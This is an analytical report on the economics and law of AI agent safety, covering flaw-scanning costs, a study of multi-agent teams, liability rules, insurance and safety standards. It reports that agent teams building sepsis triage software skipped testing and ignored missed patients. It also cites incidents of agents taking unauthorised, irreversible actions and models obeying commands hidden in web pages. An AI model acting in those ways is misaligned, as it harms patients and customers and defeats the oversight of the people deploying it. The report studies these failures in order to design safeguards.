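Cheap scans may not be enough to make agents safer, because checking and fixing the flaws they find can cost much more than the scans themselves. Suppose an AI scan of the refund agent's connections to a retailer's systems costs $500 and finds 40 possible flaws. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours checking each one, for a total of $8,000. Half the flaws turn out to be real and take five hours each to fix, which adds $10,000. The scan is less than 3% of the $18,500 total, so making it free would barely reduce the cost of a safer product. A deployer with thin margins could have enough money to find all 20 real flaws but not enough to fix them.

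It could then be worse off than before, because attackers can run similar scans. So far there is little sign of this happening with the flaws Glasswing found. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two of those flaws.

Other safeguards follow the same pattern. AI makes it cheaper to write test cases, read logs and run automated checks, but human review costs as much as before. The Coinkite theft is a warning to deployers that respond by replacing their reviewers with another model.

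### Naming a safety lead

Deployers can make some safety improvements just by changing how they organise their agents. Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, and a team can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens and what prevents it.

In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't meet both. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, the budget would pay for treating only 14.

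In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team built it than when the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

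The researchers then tried several remedies. In one, the manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change anyone's code. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team, about as much as going back to a single agent. Having a safety lead worked unevenly on two of the models. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements, which the manager shared with the whole team, raised the gain to 32 points and made the result more reliable.

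More expensive remedies did worse. One gave each of the eight coders its own reviewer, which nearly doubled the size of the team, but this didn't close the gap even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either.

This seems to happen because responsibility gets lost between agents. Agents in a team were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. A refund desk could fail in the same way if one agent reads the complaint, another finds the order and a third sends the money, but none checks that the right person got paid.

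Appointing an existing agent as safety lead costs little because it takes only a few sentences of instructions, although the lead uses more model calls if it tests and repairs the whole system. The improvements it makes can cost much more. For example, catching another 26% of sepsis cases means treating about seven more patients in every hundred, which adds roughly $260 to the average cost per patient even if the number of unnecessary treatments stays the same. A deployer under price pressure can easily afford to appoint a safety lead but may not want to pay to carry out its decisions.

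The results may not carry over to every deployer, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and chose tasks on which earlier research had found that teams were less safe. In a second experiment, on software that recommends news articles, the lead and the written requirements together again worked best, but lost responsibility explained less of the gap. In a third, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised one model's team's score for ethical conduct above the single agent's.

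### Whether deployers with thinner margins spend less

None of these sources links a deployer's margins to its safety spending. The Index records 45 facts about each agent, but not what its developer spends on safety. The ICONIQ survey reports AI companies' gross margins without matching figures for spending on testing or monitoring. Anthropic's ledger tracks flaws in open-source projects, many of which have no margins.

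In the Index, the big model companies disclose the most. This does not establish that profitable companies take more care, because these companies differ from the rest in many ways. They train their own models, regulators and journalists watch them closely, and some of them have reported large losses. They may also simply publish more of what they do.

Matching the Index to company accounts wouldn't solve the problem. Several developers, including Salesforce, Microsoft and SAP, publish accounts, but their margins come mostly from older products. The sample is also too small. Suppose half of deployers with healthy margins pay for outside tests, compared with 30% of those with thin margins. Researchers would need about 93 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. The Index covers 30 agents and leaves out most of the small, specialised sellers whose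 margins are under the greatest pressure.

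## Liability for harm done by agents

A deployer with no price premium to protect still has a reason to be careful if courts make it pay for the harm its agents do. Consider a filter that costs 2 cents a task and stops a hijacked agent from emailing fraudulent links to strangers. Customers rarely learn when the filter is missing, so reputation alone makes it worth buying only if the deployer's premium is at least 20 cents. But if the filter prevents 5 cents of harm per task and the deployer has to compensate every victim, installing it saves the deployer 3 cents a task, even with no premium.

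The same reasoning applies to any safeguard. A company that pays for all the harm it causes will buy every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. Price competition then favours safety, as it did with the fraud check.

In practice companies pay for only part of the harm. The people who receive the links may not know whose agent sent them, and many lose too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. If one victim in five gets compensation, the filter saves the deployer only 1 cent a task, which is less than it costs. Liability still helps, because it cuts the filter's net cost to 1 cent, which lowers the premium the deployer needs from 20 cents to 10. Courts could multiply damages by five to make up for the victims who never sue, but that works only if the deployer can pay the larger sum.

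### What a court has to know

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than it should have. Under strict liability, it pays whenever its product or activity causes the harm, however careful it was.

American lawyers often test for negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI and counts content filters, human oversight and bans on creating certain sub-agents as precautions. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P has to be the reduction. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million harm, for instance by letting an attacker into thousands of shoppers' accounts, and a $200,000 safeguard would cut the chance to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected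 harm by $500,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so a deployer without it is negligent under the formula.

To reach that verdict, a court has to estimate what the safeguard costs, how much it lowers the risk and how large the harm would be. The reduction in risk is the hardest to estimate, because a defence that does well on one set of tests can do much worse on another.

The court also has to decide whether the deployer should have foreseen the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses British law, argues that negligence is hard to apply to people who use agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction. It expects this difficulty to lessen as the risks become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the difficulty is already much smaller, because a company only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens,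 and published incidents have already shown agents taking unauthorised and irreversible actions. A deployer whose agent wipes customer accounts could then hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The argument is weaker for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

Strict liability is much easier for a court to apply, because the court has to establish only that the agent caused the harm and how large the harm was. The deployer, which knows its own agent best, weighs the costs and benefits of safeguards itself. Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but must show that the product was defective, so the court again has to consider some of the questions about what a better design would have done.

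A deployer with ample money would buy the $200,000 safeguard under either rule. It would otherwise expect to pay $1 million a year in damages. With the safeguard, its total expected cost is $200,000 under negligence, because a careful company owes no damages, and $700,000 under strict liability, because it still expects to pay damages from the remaining 1% risk.

The difference between strict liability and negligence matters for decisions that courts don't examine. Suppose the agent is worth $600,000 a year to the deployer and its customers together, but does more harm than that even with the safeguard. Strict liability would lead the deployer to withdraw the agent, but negligence would not, because a careful deployer doesn't have to pay for the remaining losses and the victims bear them. Strict liability also rewards care that a court would struggle to observe, such as staff actually reading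 refund requests before they approve them.

Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule suits agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) favours strict or product liability for defective AI systems that work as simple tools. Where a person and an agent shared the decisions, it proposes that courts examine how the two worked together and compare their fault. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that AI's complexity can stop a victim from proving negligence even when someone probably made a mistake. It considers strict liability workable, but private insurance a more efficient way to handle unexpected harm, as with car accidents and medical bills.

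### When the deployer cannot pay

All of this assumes that the deployer can pay for the harm its agents cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a judgment-proof company, one too poor to pay for the harm it might cause, has less reason to prevent that harm. For example, a person with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 judgment has no more reason to prevent the accident than if the judgment were $30,000.

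Suppose a deployer has $2 million in assets and its agent has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm. Even under strict liability, the deployer can lose only $2 million, so a safeguard that cuts the chance to 1% is worth $20,000 to the deployer's owners. They would not spend $200,000 on the safeguard, although it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm.

| Deployer's assets | What the safeguard saves it under strict liability | What the safeguard saves it under negligence |
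|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20,000, so it declines | $40,000, so it declines |
| $15 million | $150,000, so it declines | $300,000, so it buys |
| $25 million | $250,000, so it buys | $500,000, so it buys |
| $50 million or more | $500,000, so it buys | $1 million, so it buys |

Negligence works better for companies of moderate wealth because a deployer that buys the safeguard escapes liability. Buying it removes the whole 2% chance of losing its assets, rather than half of that chance as under strict liability. The safeguard is therefore worthwhile for a deployer with $10 million in assets under negligence, compared with $20 million under strict liability. Shavell also finds that negligence does better in general, for care that takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds the reverse when care costs money, so the ranking depends on the model. In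 this example, negligence keeps its advantage even if the deployer pays for the safeguard out of the same assets, because that lowers the strict-liability threshold only to $19.8 million.

Thin margins make such deployers common by leaving them little profit to save. The refund agent that sells a million tickets at $1.00 each earns a net profit of $100,000 a year. Its owners would need 20 years to save $2 million and 200 years to save $20 million. A deployer also rents its models and computing power, so it has no factory for a court to seize.

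The owners would also lose the business's future profits. At the discount rate used earlier, a premium of 40 cents on a million tickets a year is worth about $3.3 million, so a deployer with $2 million in assets has $5.3 million at stake. A price war that cuts the price to 80 cents halves the value of the premium and reduces the stake to $3.7 million. Neither amount is nearly large enough to justify the safeguard.

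Easy entry makes the problem worse, because competition favours companies that cannot pay full damages. Under strict liability, a rich deployer with a million tickets a year pays 70 cents a ticket for the safeguard and the remaining damages. A rival with only $2 million in assets skips the safeguard and expects to pay 4 cents a ticket in damages. The rival can undercut the careful company by a wide margin while doing twice as much harm. A rich company can get the same advantage by putting its agent in a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts make the parent pay.

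The problem arises only when the harm exceeds the deployer's assets. A company with $2 million can pay for a $60 refund sent to the wrong person, so liability gives it the full incentive to prevent such a mistake.

### Insurance, capital and richer defendants

Governments could require every deployer to carry liability insurance. Shavell notes that most American states already require this of drivers. If the insurer can see whether the deployer has the safeguard, a premium that just covers expected claims is $1 million a year without it and $500,000 with it. The deployer then saves $500,000 by spending $200,000 on the safeguard, just as it would if it were rich enough to pay the claims itself.

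If the insurer cannot see whether the safeguard is in place, it has to charge the same premium either way. The deployer then saves nothing by being careful, not even the $20,000 it would have saved without insurance. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a poor deployer less careful, as *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) confirms. An insurer can easily check that an agent has a spending limit. It is much harder to tell whether tired reviewers are approving everything, and a deployer can turn off a fraud check the day after an inspection.

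Insurance would also drive some companies out of business. At a million tickets a year, the safeguard and the lower insurance premium together cost 70 cents a ticket, which is more than the refund agent's entire price premium. Closure would be the right result if the agent did that much harm, but an insurer that overestimated the harm could drive a safe agent out of the market.

A minimum capital rule has a similar effect on care. A deployer with just over $20 million of its own at risk would buy the safeguard even under strict liability, without an insurer monitoring it. But the rule would exclude a company with $5 million that was willing to pay for all the harm it could expect to cause. It would also leave fewer, larger deployers. Their margins might be higher, but a flaw in any one agent would reach more customers.

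Courts could instead extend liability to a richer company. Shavell expects this to work to the extent that the richer company has its own assets at stake and can control what the poorer one does. A large model provider could pay $50 million. It could also protect all deployers by making its model harder to hijack, and refuse to serve those without safeguards. But if it can't tell careful deployers from careless ones, it will have to raise everyone's fees by the same amount, and deployers will gain no more from being careful than they would with an uninformed insurer.

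A large retailer that uses the agent could also pay, and it sees the agent at work every day, but a small shop might have less money than the deployer.

In Tsoy's model, moving accident costs from the deployer to the provider does not change safety spending, but that result assumes the deployer would have paid those costs. If the deployer has $2 million and the harm is $50 million, making the provider liable adds $48 million in costs that neither company previously took into account.

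Criminal penalties can deter people who have no assets to lose, though Shavell warns that they are costly to impose. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to deter cyberattacks by rogue agents.

### Europe's new product liability rules

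The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer, as does one that sells the system under its own name. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defective product, even without proof that they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

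Several provisions suit agents well. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If an attacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update, or a missing security update, under its control. A deployer that runs its agent on rented servers keeps that control for as long as it supplies the service.

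The Directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctions. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Manufacturers can rebut each of these presumptions. They can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available at the time.

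But the Directive covers only certain kinds of harm, and only when people rather than companies suffer it. It excludes most of what can go wrong when an agent handles refunds.

| What a defective agent does | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Injures someone, for example by setting a machine wrongly | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| Destroys a person's private photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them for free |
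| Pays a retailer's money to a thief | No, because the victim is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| Wipes a retailer's customer records | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Emails a link that costs a stranger their savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Leaks a shopper's address | Not by itself, though data protection law may apply |

Victims of harms the Directive excludes can still sue under contract or national negligence law. But the Directive's liability rules create no incentive to spend on the filter against fraudulent links, the safeguard for which such an incentive is most needed.

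The Directive partly solves the judgment-proof problem for the harm it covers. If a defective model made the agent defective, the victim can claim the whole sum from either the deployer or the model provider. The provider can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the deployer's design, so if the deployer made an error in connecting the agent to a medical device, the victim could claim only from the deployer. The Directive does not require companies to hold insurance or minimum capital, though member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

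It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A deployer that builds on such a model is liable for the model's defects, and no provider shares that liability.

The change will be gradual. The 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product, still govern agents already on sale, although a substantial update can turn an old agent into a new product. Member states also have to write the Directive into their own law by 9 December, and until they do, one private party usually cannot sue another under it. Januschewsky (2026) pointed out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's consultation on its bill ended on 12 November and that the government had sent nothing to parliament by 4 December.

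A separate European proposal on AI liability will not fill the gaps soon, because the Commission withdrew it in 2025, three years after proposing it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. Brando Benifei, an Italian member who supports new rules, spoke with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies.

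### American statutes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

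The law therefore changes less than it may seem to. It creates no strict liability, so a victim still has to prove negligence or find another ground for the claim. A deployer can't blame its agent, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the retailer was mostly at fault.

Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create federal product liability for AI systems. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. According to PolicyRisk, breaking a safety law would count as a defect. PolicyRisk also lists three senators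 who joined as sponsors in March 2026.

The bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the last action BillTrack50 records. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Some states are deciding how companies should share the blame, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, according to how much each was to blame. The effect on victims depends on whether each company owes only its own share. Suppose a court finds a deployer 80% responsible for a $50 million harm and its provider 20%. If each owes only its own share and the deployer has $2 million, the victims get $12 million. If each is liable for the whole sum, as under the European Directive, the provider has to pay whatever the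 deployer cannot.

Juries may also adjust the shares of blame to get the result they want. The same paper cites a study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half the blame on the victim in states where such victims recover nothing than in states without that cut-off.

### Companies answering for their AI

In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada refused the claim. As the tribunal understood its argument, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

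The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although the airline had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. So in a simple case, a judge can find negligence without understanding the AI. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts.

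The Munich Regional Court went further on 9 June 2026, when it held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI search summaries, which had linked two publishers to scams (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. This argument failed, as did Air Canada's similar argument that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on its website. In *AI and Liability* (2026), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue more generally that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, so the deployer should be as responsible for it as for a human employee.

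In July, a United States court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over false AI statements about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling doesn't settle whether Google is liable.

These cases involve AI that made false statements, not agents that moved money or deleted records. The rulings show that companies can't blame their software, but the defendants could easily pay, so the rulings don't help the victims of a deployer that has only $2 million. *Moffatt* does affect deployers indirectly, because it put the loss on the business that used the chatbot. That gives other businesses a reason to choose their suppliers carefully or to pass the loss back to them by contract.

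### How contracts move losses

Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a retailer that sends the refund agent 100,000 tickets a year at $1.00 each could recover at most $100,000. If the agent's failure costs the retailer $2 million, it bears the other $1.9 million. The deployer may have accepted a similar cap from its model provider. The deployer pays 20 cents a ticket for model access on a million tickets a year, so the provider would owe it at most $200,000, even if a flaw in the model caused the whole loss.

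Such limits do not affect a $60 refund, but they matter for rare, large losses, which a deployer with few assets already has too little reason to prevent.

Contracts can also strengthen incentives. Suppose each account that an agent wipes costs the retailer $10,000. At the error rates used earlier, a careless agent wipes an account once in 500,000 tickets and a careful one once in 2 million, so a promise to repay the loss in full costs the careless deployer 2 cents a ticket and the careful one half a cent. The careful deployer can therefore sell the promise more cheaply, and a retailer that cannot judge the agents can compare the prices of the promises. This works only if the deployer can pay. If one flaw wiped accounts for all of a deployer's customers and did $50 million of damage, a deployer with $2 million could repay only 4 cents on the dollar.

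A contract between two companies does not bind an injured third party, who can sue whichever company the law makes liable. The European Directive also forbids contracts that limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The companies may still agree on which of them ultimately pays. For example, a small software company can ask a larger manufacturer that builds its software into a product not to reclaim compensation from it. A manufacturer that agrees has more reason to check the software first.

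Consumers who use agents themselves may have to bear the loss. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will have to cover any money it loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Those customers cannot easily judge an agent's safeguards, and the European Directive does not cover purely financial losses.

### What insurers exclude

Insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies just as the law begins to assign liability for them. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has written three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy.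 Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to injury and damage under cover for products and completed work. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton (2026) for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies either.

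An insurance exclusion for AI affects rich and poor deployers differently. A deployer with $60 million and full insurance has no financial reason to buy the $200,000 safeguard if its premium doesn't depend on its safeguards. If the insurer excludes AI, the deployer's own money is at risk and the safeguard becomes worth buying. A deployer with $2 million still won't buy it after losing its cover, and its victims lose the insurer that might have paid them.

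Nobody yet knows how far the exclusions reach. If an agent recommends a refund and a clerk approves it without looking, a court may have to decide whether the loss arose out of AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. Marsh, a large insurance broker, opposes broad exclusions because, according to one of its executives, AI will be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers are paid to arrange cover, so they have an interest in keeping AI insurable.

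### Whether premiums reward safeguards

A few newer companies want to both monitor and insure agents. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that monitors an agent continuously would notice if the deployer turned off a fraud check, so it could make the premium depend on the deployer's care, as Shavell's theory requires. But $10 million would not pay a single $50 million claim. Harbor would need backing from larger insurers or low policy limits, and low limits would leave the worst harms uninsured.

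There is hardly any public evidence that insurers charge less for agents with better safeguards. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that there had been very few claims so far, which leaves insurers little to base a discount on. The checks they use for ordinary cyber insurance may be a poor substitute for claims data. By Kenneally's count, standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She sells an alternative, so the figure needs confirmation, but if it is roughly right, a discount for those controls would reward spending that rarely helps in AI incidents.

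More claims data will not quickly solve this for rare harms. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly risk of disaster from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, an insurer would need about 2,300 years of combined experience from deployers that have the safeguard and another 2,300 from deployers that don't. A thousand insured deployers would take more than four years to supply that much, and their agents would have changed many times by then. Until then, insurers would have to rely on tests, inspections and near misses.

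Insurers can price frequent losses far more easily than rare ones. If a check halves wrong refunds from one in 500 tickets to one in 1,000, an insurer could detect the effect by comparing about 23,500 tickets with the check to 23,500 without it. A deployer with a million tickets a year handles about 47,000 in under three weeks, but it can run the same comparison without an insurer.

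## Standards, certification and conditions of model access

A minimum standard sets a level of safety below which nobody may sell or use a product, so unlike damages and insurance claims, it can work before anyone gets hurt. A deployer that pays 2 cents a task for a filter that protects strangers from fraudulent links can lose retailers to a rival that charges 2 cents less. If the law requires the filter in every agent that can send email, all deployers pay the 2 cents and the careful one doesn't lose customers for using it. Deployers still compete on price, but they can't cut their prices by leaving out the filter.

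### What a floor does for careful sellers

A floor can also bring back sellers that a market has driven out. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland studied markets where buyers know the product's average quality but can't tell one seller from another. All sellers then get the same price, and the best ones leave because it doesn't cover their costs. Suppose equal numbers of deployers sell the three agents below, and retailers pay what the average agent is worth to them.

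| Agent | Cost per task | Worth to a retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 35 cents | 36 cents |
| Careful | 45 cents | 60 cents |
| Very careful | 59 cents | 78 cents |

With all three agents on sale, the average agent is worth 58 cents. That is one cent too little to keep the very careful deployers in the market, and once they leave, the average drops to 48 cents. Banning the careless agent raises the average to 60 cents, which brings the very careful deployers back, and the price settles at 69 cents. The only loss from the ban is the one cent by which a careless agent's worth exceeded its cost.

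Leland found that minimum quality standards help most where buyers care a lot about quality and improving it doesn't cost much. They help less where many buyers would accept the lowest quality, such as shops whose agents only tell customers where their parcels are. He also expected an industry that writes its own standard to set it too high more often than too low, because a high standard keeps competitors out.

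Minimum standards also make reputation more effective. In the earlier example, a deployer that could secretly drop 10 cents' worth of safeguards needed a premium of 5 cents to stay careful. If inspectors ensure that every agent has the most basic 6 cents' worth, cheating saves only 4 cents and a premium of 2 cents is enough. Prices can then fall further in a price war before deployers have a reason to cheat.

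### What it does to prices and entry

A minimum quality standard may help buyers even when they can already see quality. Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) describes two sellers who avoid a price war by offering different levels of quality. A minimum standard forces the worse seller to improve. The better seller also improves to stay distinct, but the quality gap still narrows, so the two compete harder on price. In Ronnen's model, a well-chosen standard benefits every buyer, mostly at the better seller's expense. This result depends on how the sellers compete. Tommaso Valletti showed in 2000 that a mild standard lowers total welfare if they compete over how much to sell, as Tsoy's deployers do.

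Ronnen treats quality as a fixed cost, and many requirements in a standard for agents would also be fixed costs. A compulsory test that costs $100,000 a year adds 10 cents to the cost of each ticket for a deployer that handles a million tickets a year. For a deployer that handles 100,000, it adds $1.00, which is the whole price of the refund agent. Such a rule would put many small deployers out of business, including some whose agents are safe, and protect large ones from newcomers who might have charged less. Rules about the product itself, such as requiring the 2-cent filter, affect large and small deployers about equally.

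### When a weak standard backfires

A standard can even reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game between one model provider and one deployer. The provider brings the model to a safety level g. The deployer then raises it to a final level s, and the two share the revenue, which grows with s. In the simplest version their profits are

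provider: δrs − c₀g²

deployer: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. Because of the squared terms, each additional unit costs a company more than the one before.

Suppose r is 2, the companies split the revenue equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. The provider then earns s − g² and the deployer earns s − (s − g)². The deployer adds 0.5 to whatever level of safety it receives, because adding more would cost it more than it brings in. The provider can predict this, so it expects a final level of g + 0.5 and earns the most by choosing g = 0.5. The final safety level is 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

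Now the government requires the deployer to reach a safety level of at least 0.8, when the market is already at 1.0. The provider can then invest nothing and rely on the law to make the deployer reach 0.8 alone. The deployer's profit falls to 0.16, which is still better than leaving the market. The provider earns 0.80 with no costs, more than the 0.75 it earned before, so it stops investing and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Without the law, the provider would have earned only 0.5 by investing nothing, because the deployer would have stopped at 0.5.

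| Required of the deployer | Required of the provider | Provider supplies | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | Nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | Nothing | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Also requiring the provider to invest 0.5 restores safety to its original level. In this example, floors on the deployer between 0.75 and 1.0 reduce safety. Lower floors have no effect. Higher floors raise safety, but the provider then invests just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. The range of floors that reduce safety is wider when the provider is stronger. If the provider took three-quarters of the revenue, the range would run from about 0.63 to 1.0.

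The last row of the table is more encouraging, since both companies earn more under two strict floors than under no rules. They could not have reached this result on their own. If the provider had supplied 0.6 because the deployer promised 1.2, the deployer would have earned slightly more by stopping at 1.1, and the provider would have ended up with 0.74. The law makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

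They prove that some weak floor on the deployer backfires however the two companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes everything. They also simulate a game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. In one run with three deployers in different fields, a floor on the deployers alone lowered safety in two of the fields and overall.

### Why Tsoy finds no such effect

In Tsoy's model of competing deployers, a safety floor never lowers safety, whether it applies to the deployers or to the provider. Each deployer aims for a particular total level of safety, 6.2 in the earlier example with ten deployers, and adds whatever the provider does not supply. A floor of 5 therefore changes nothing. With a floor of 8, the provider still supplies 2.5, and each deployer adds 5.5 instead of 3.7. This raises each deployer's combined cost of training and preventable accidents by about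 4%, and a floor of 12 would raise it by 28%. Tsoy warns that a strict enough floor could make deployers give up the model or drive the provider out of the market.

A moderate minimum safety standard for the model provider leaves safety unchanged but saves money, because the extra training it requires replaces separate spending by each deployer.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier game's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The costs determine how a deployer responds when the provider does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds 0.5 to whatever it receives, so anything the provider holds back is missing from the final product. In Tsoy's model, the deployer can buy more training examples at a constant price, but each prevents fewer accidents than the last, so it stops at the same total however much the provider has done.

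The two analyses also differ in when the companies bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, they agree on their shares before anyone invests, and a provider that then does nothing still collects half the revenue. In Tsoy's, they negotiate after the provider has invested, based on what the AI model is worth to the deployer. A deployer that has to do more of the safety work itself will pay less for the model, so the provider bears part of the cost of neglecting safety.

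Each set of assumptions suits some faults better than others. A deployer can enforce a refund limit by itself at a fairly steady cost, much as Tsoy assumes. Making up for a model that obeys commands hidden in a web page is much harder, and each further improvement probably costs more than the last. For that kind of fault, a weak standard for deployers with none for models could well backfire. But both games have only one provider. Real deployers can often switch models cheaply, which gives each provider a reason to keep investing.

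### When the inspector needs the customer

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and the penalties in the other game are strict enough that everyone complies. We can learn little from either game about standards that companies can break without getting caught, or about inspectors who prefer not to find violations.

Private businesses, mostly garages, carry out New York State's vehicle emissions tests. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. Repairs and servicing are worth far more to them than the test fee, and an owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year.

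In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 sites between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed for each extra rival.

The effect persisted after adjustment for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, which makes it less likely that cars in crowded areas were just in better condition. There was no such effect at 442 sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so have no customers to lose. These sites weren't more lenient when there were more test sites nearby.

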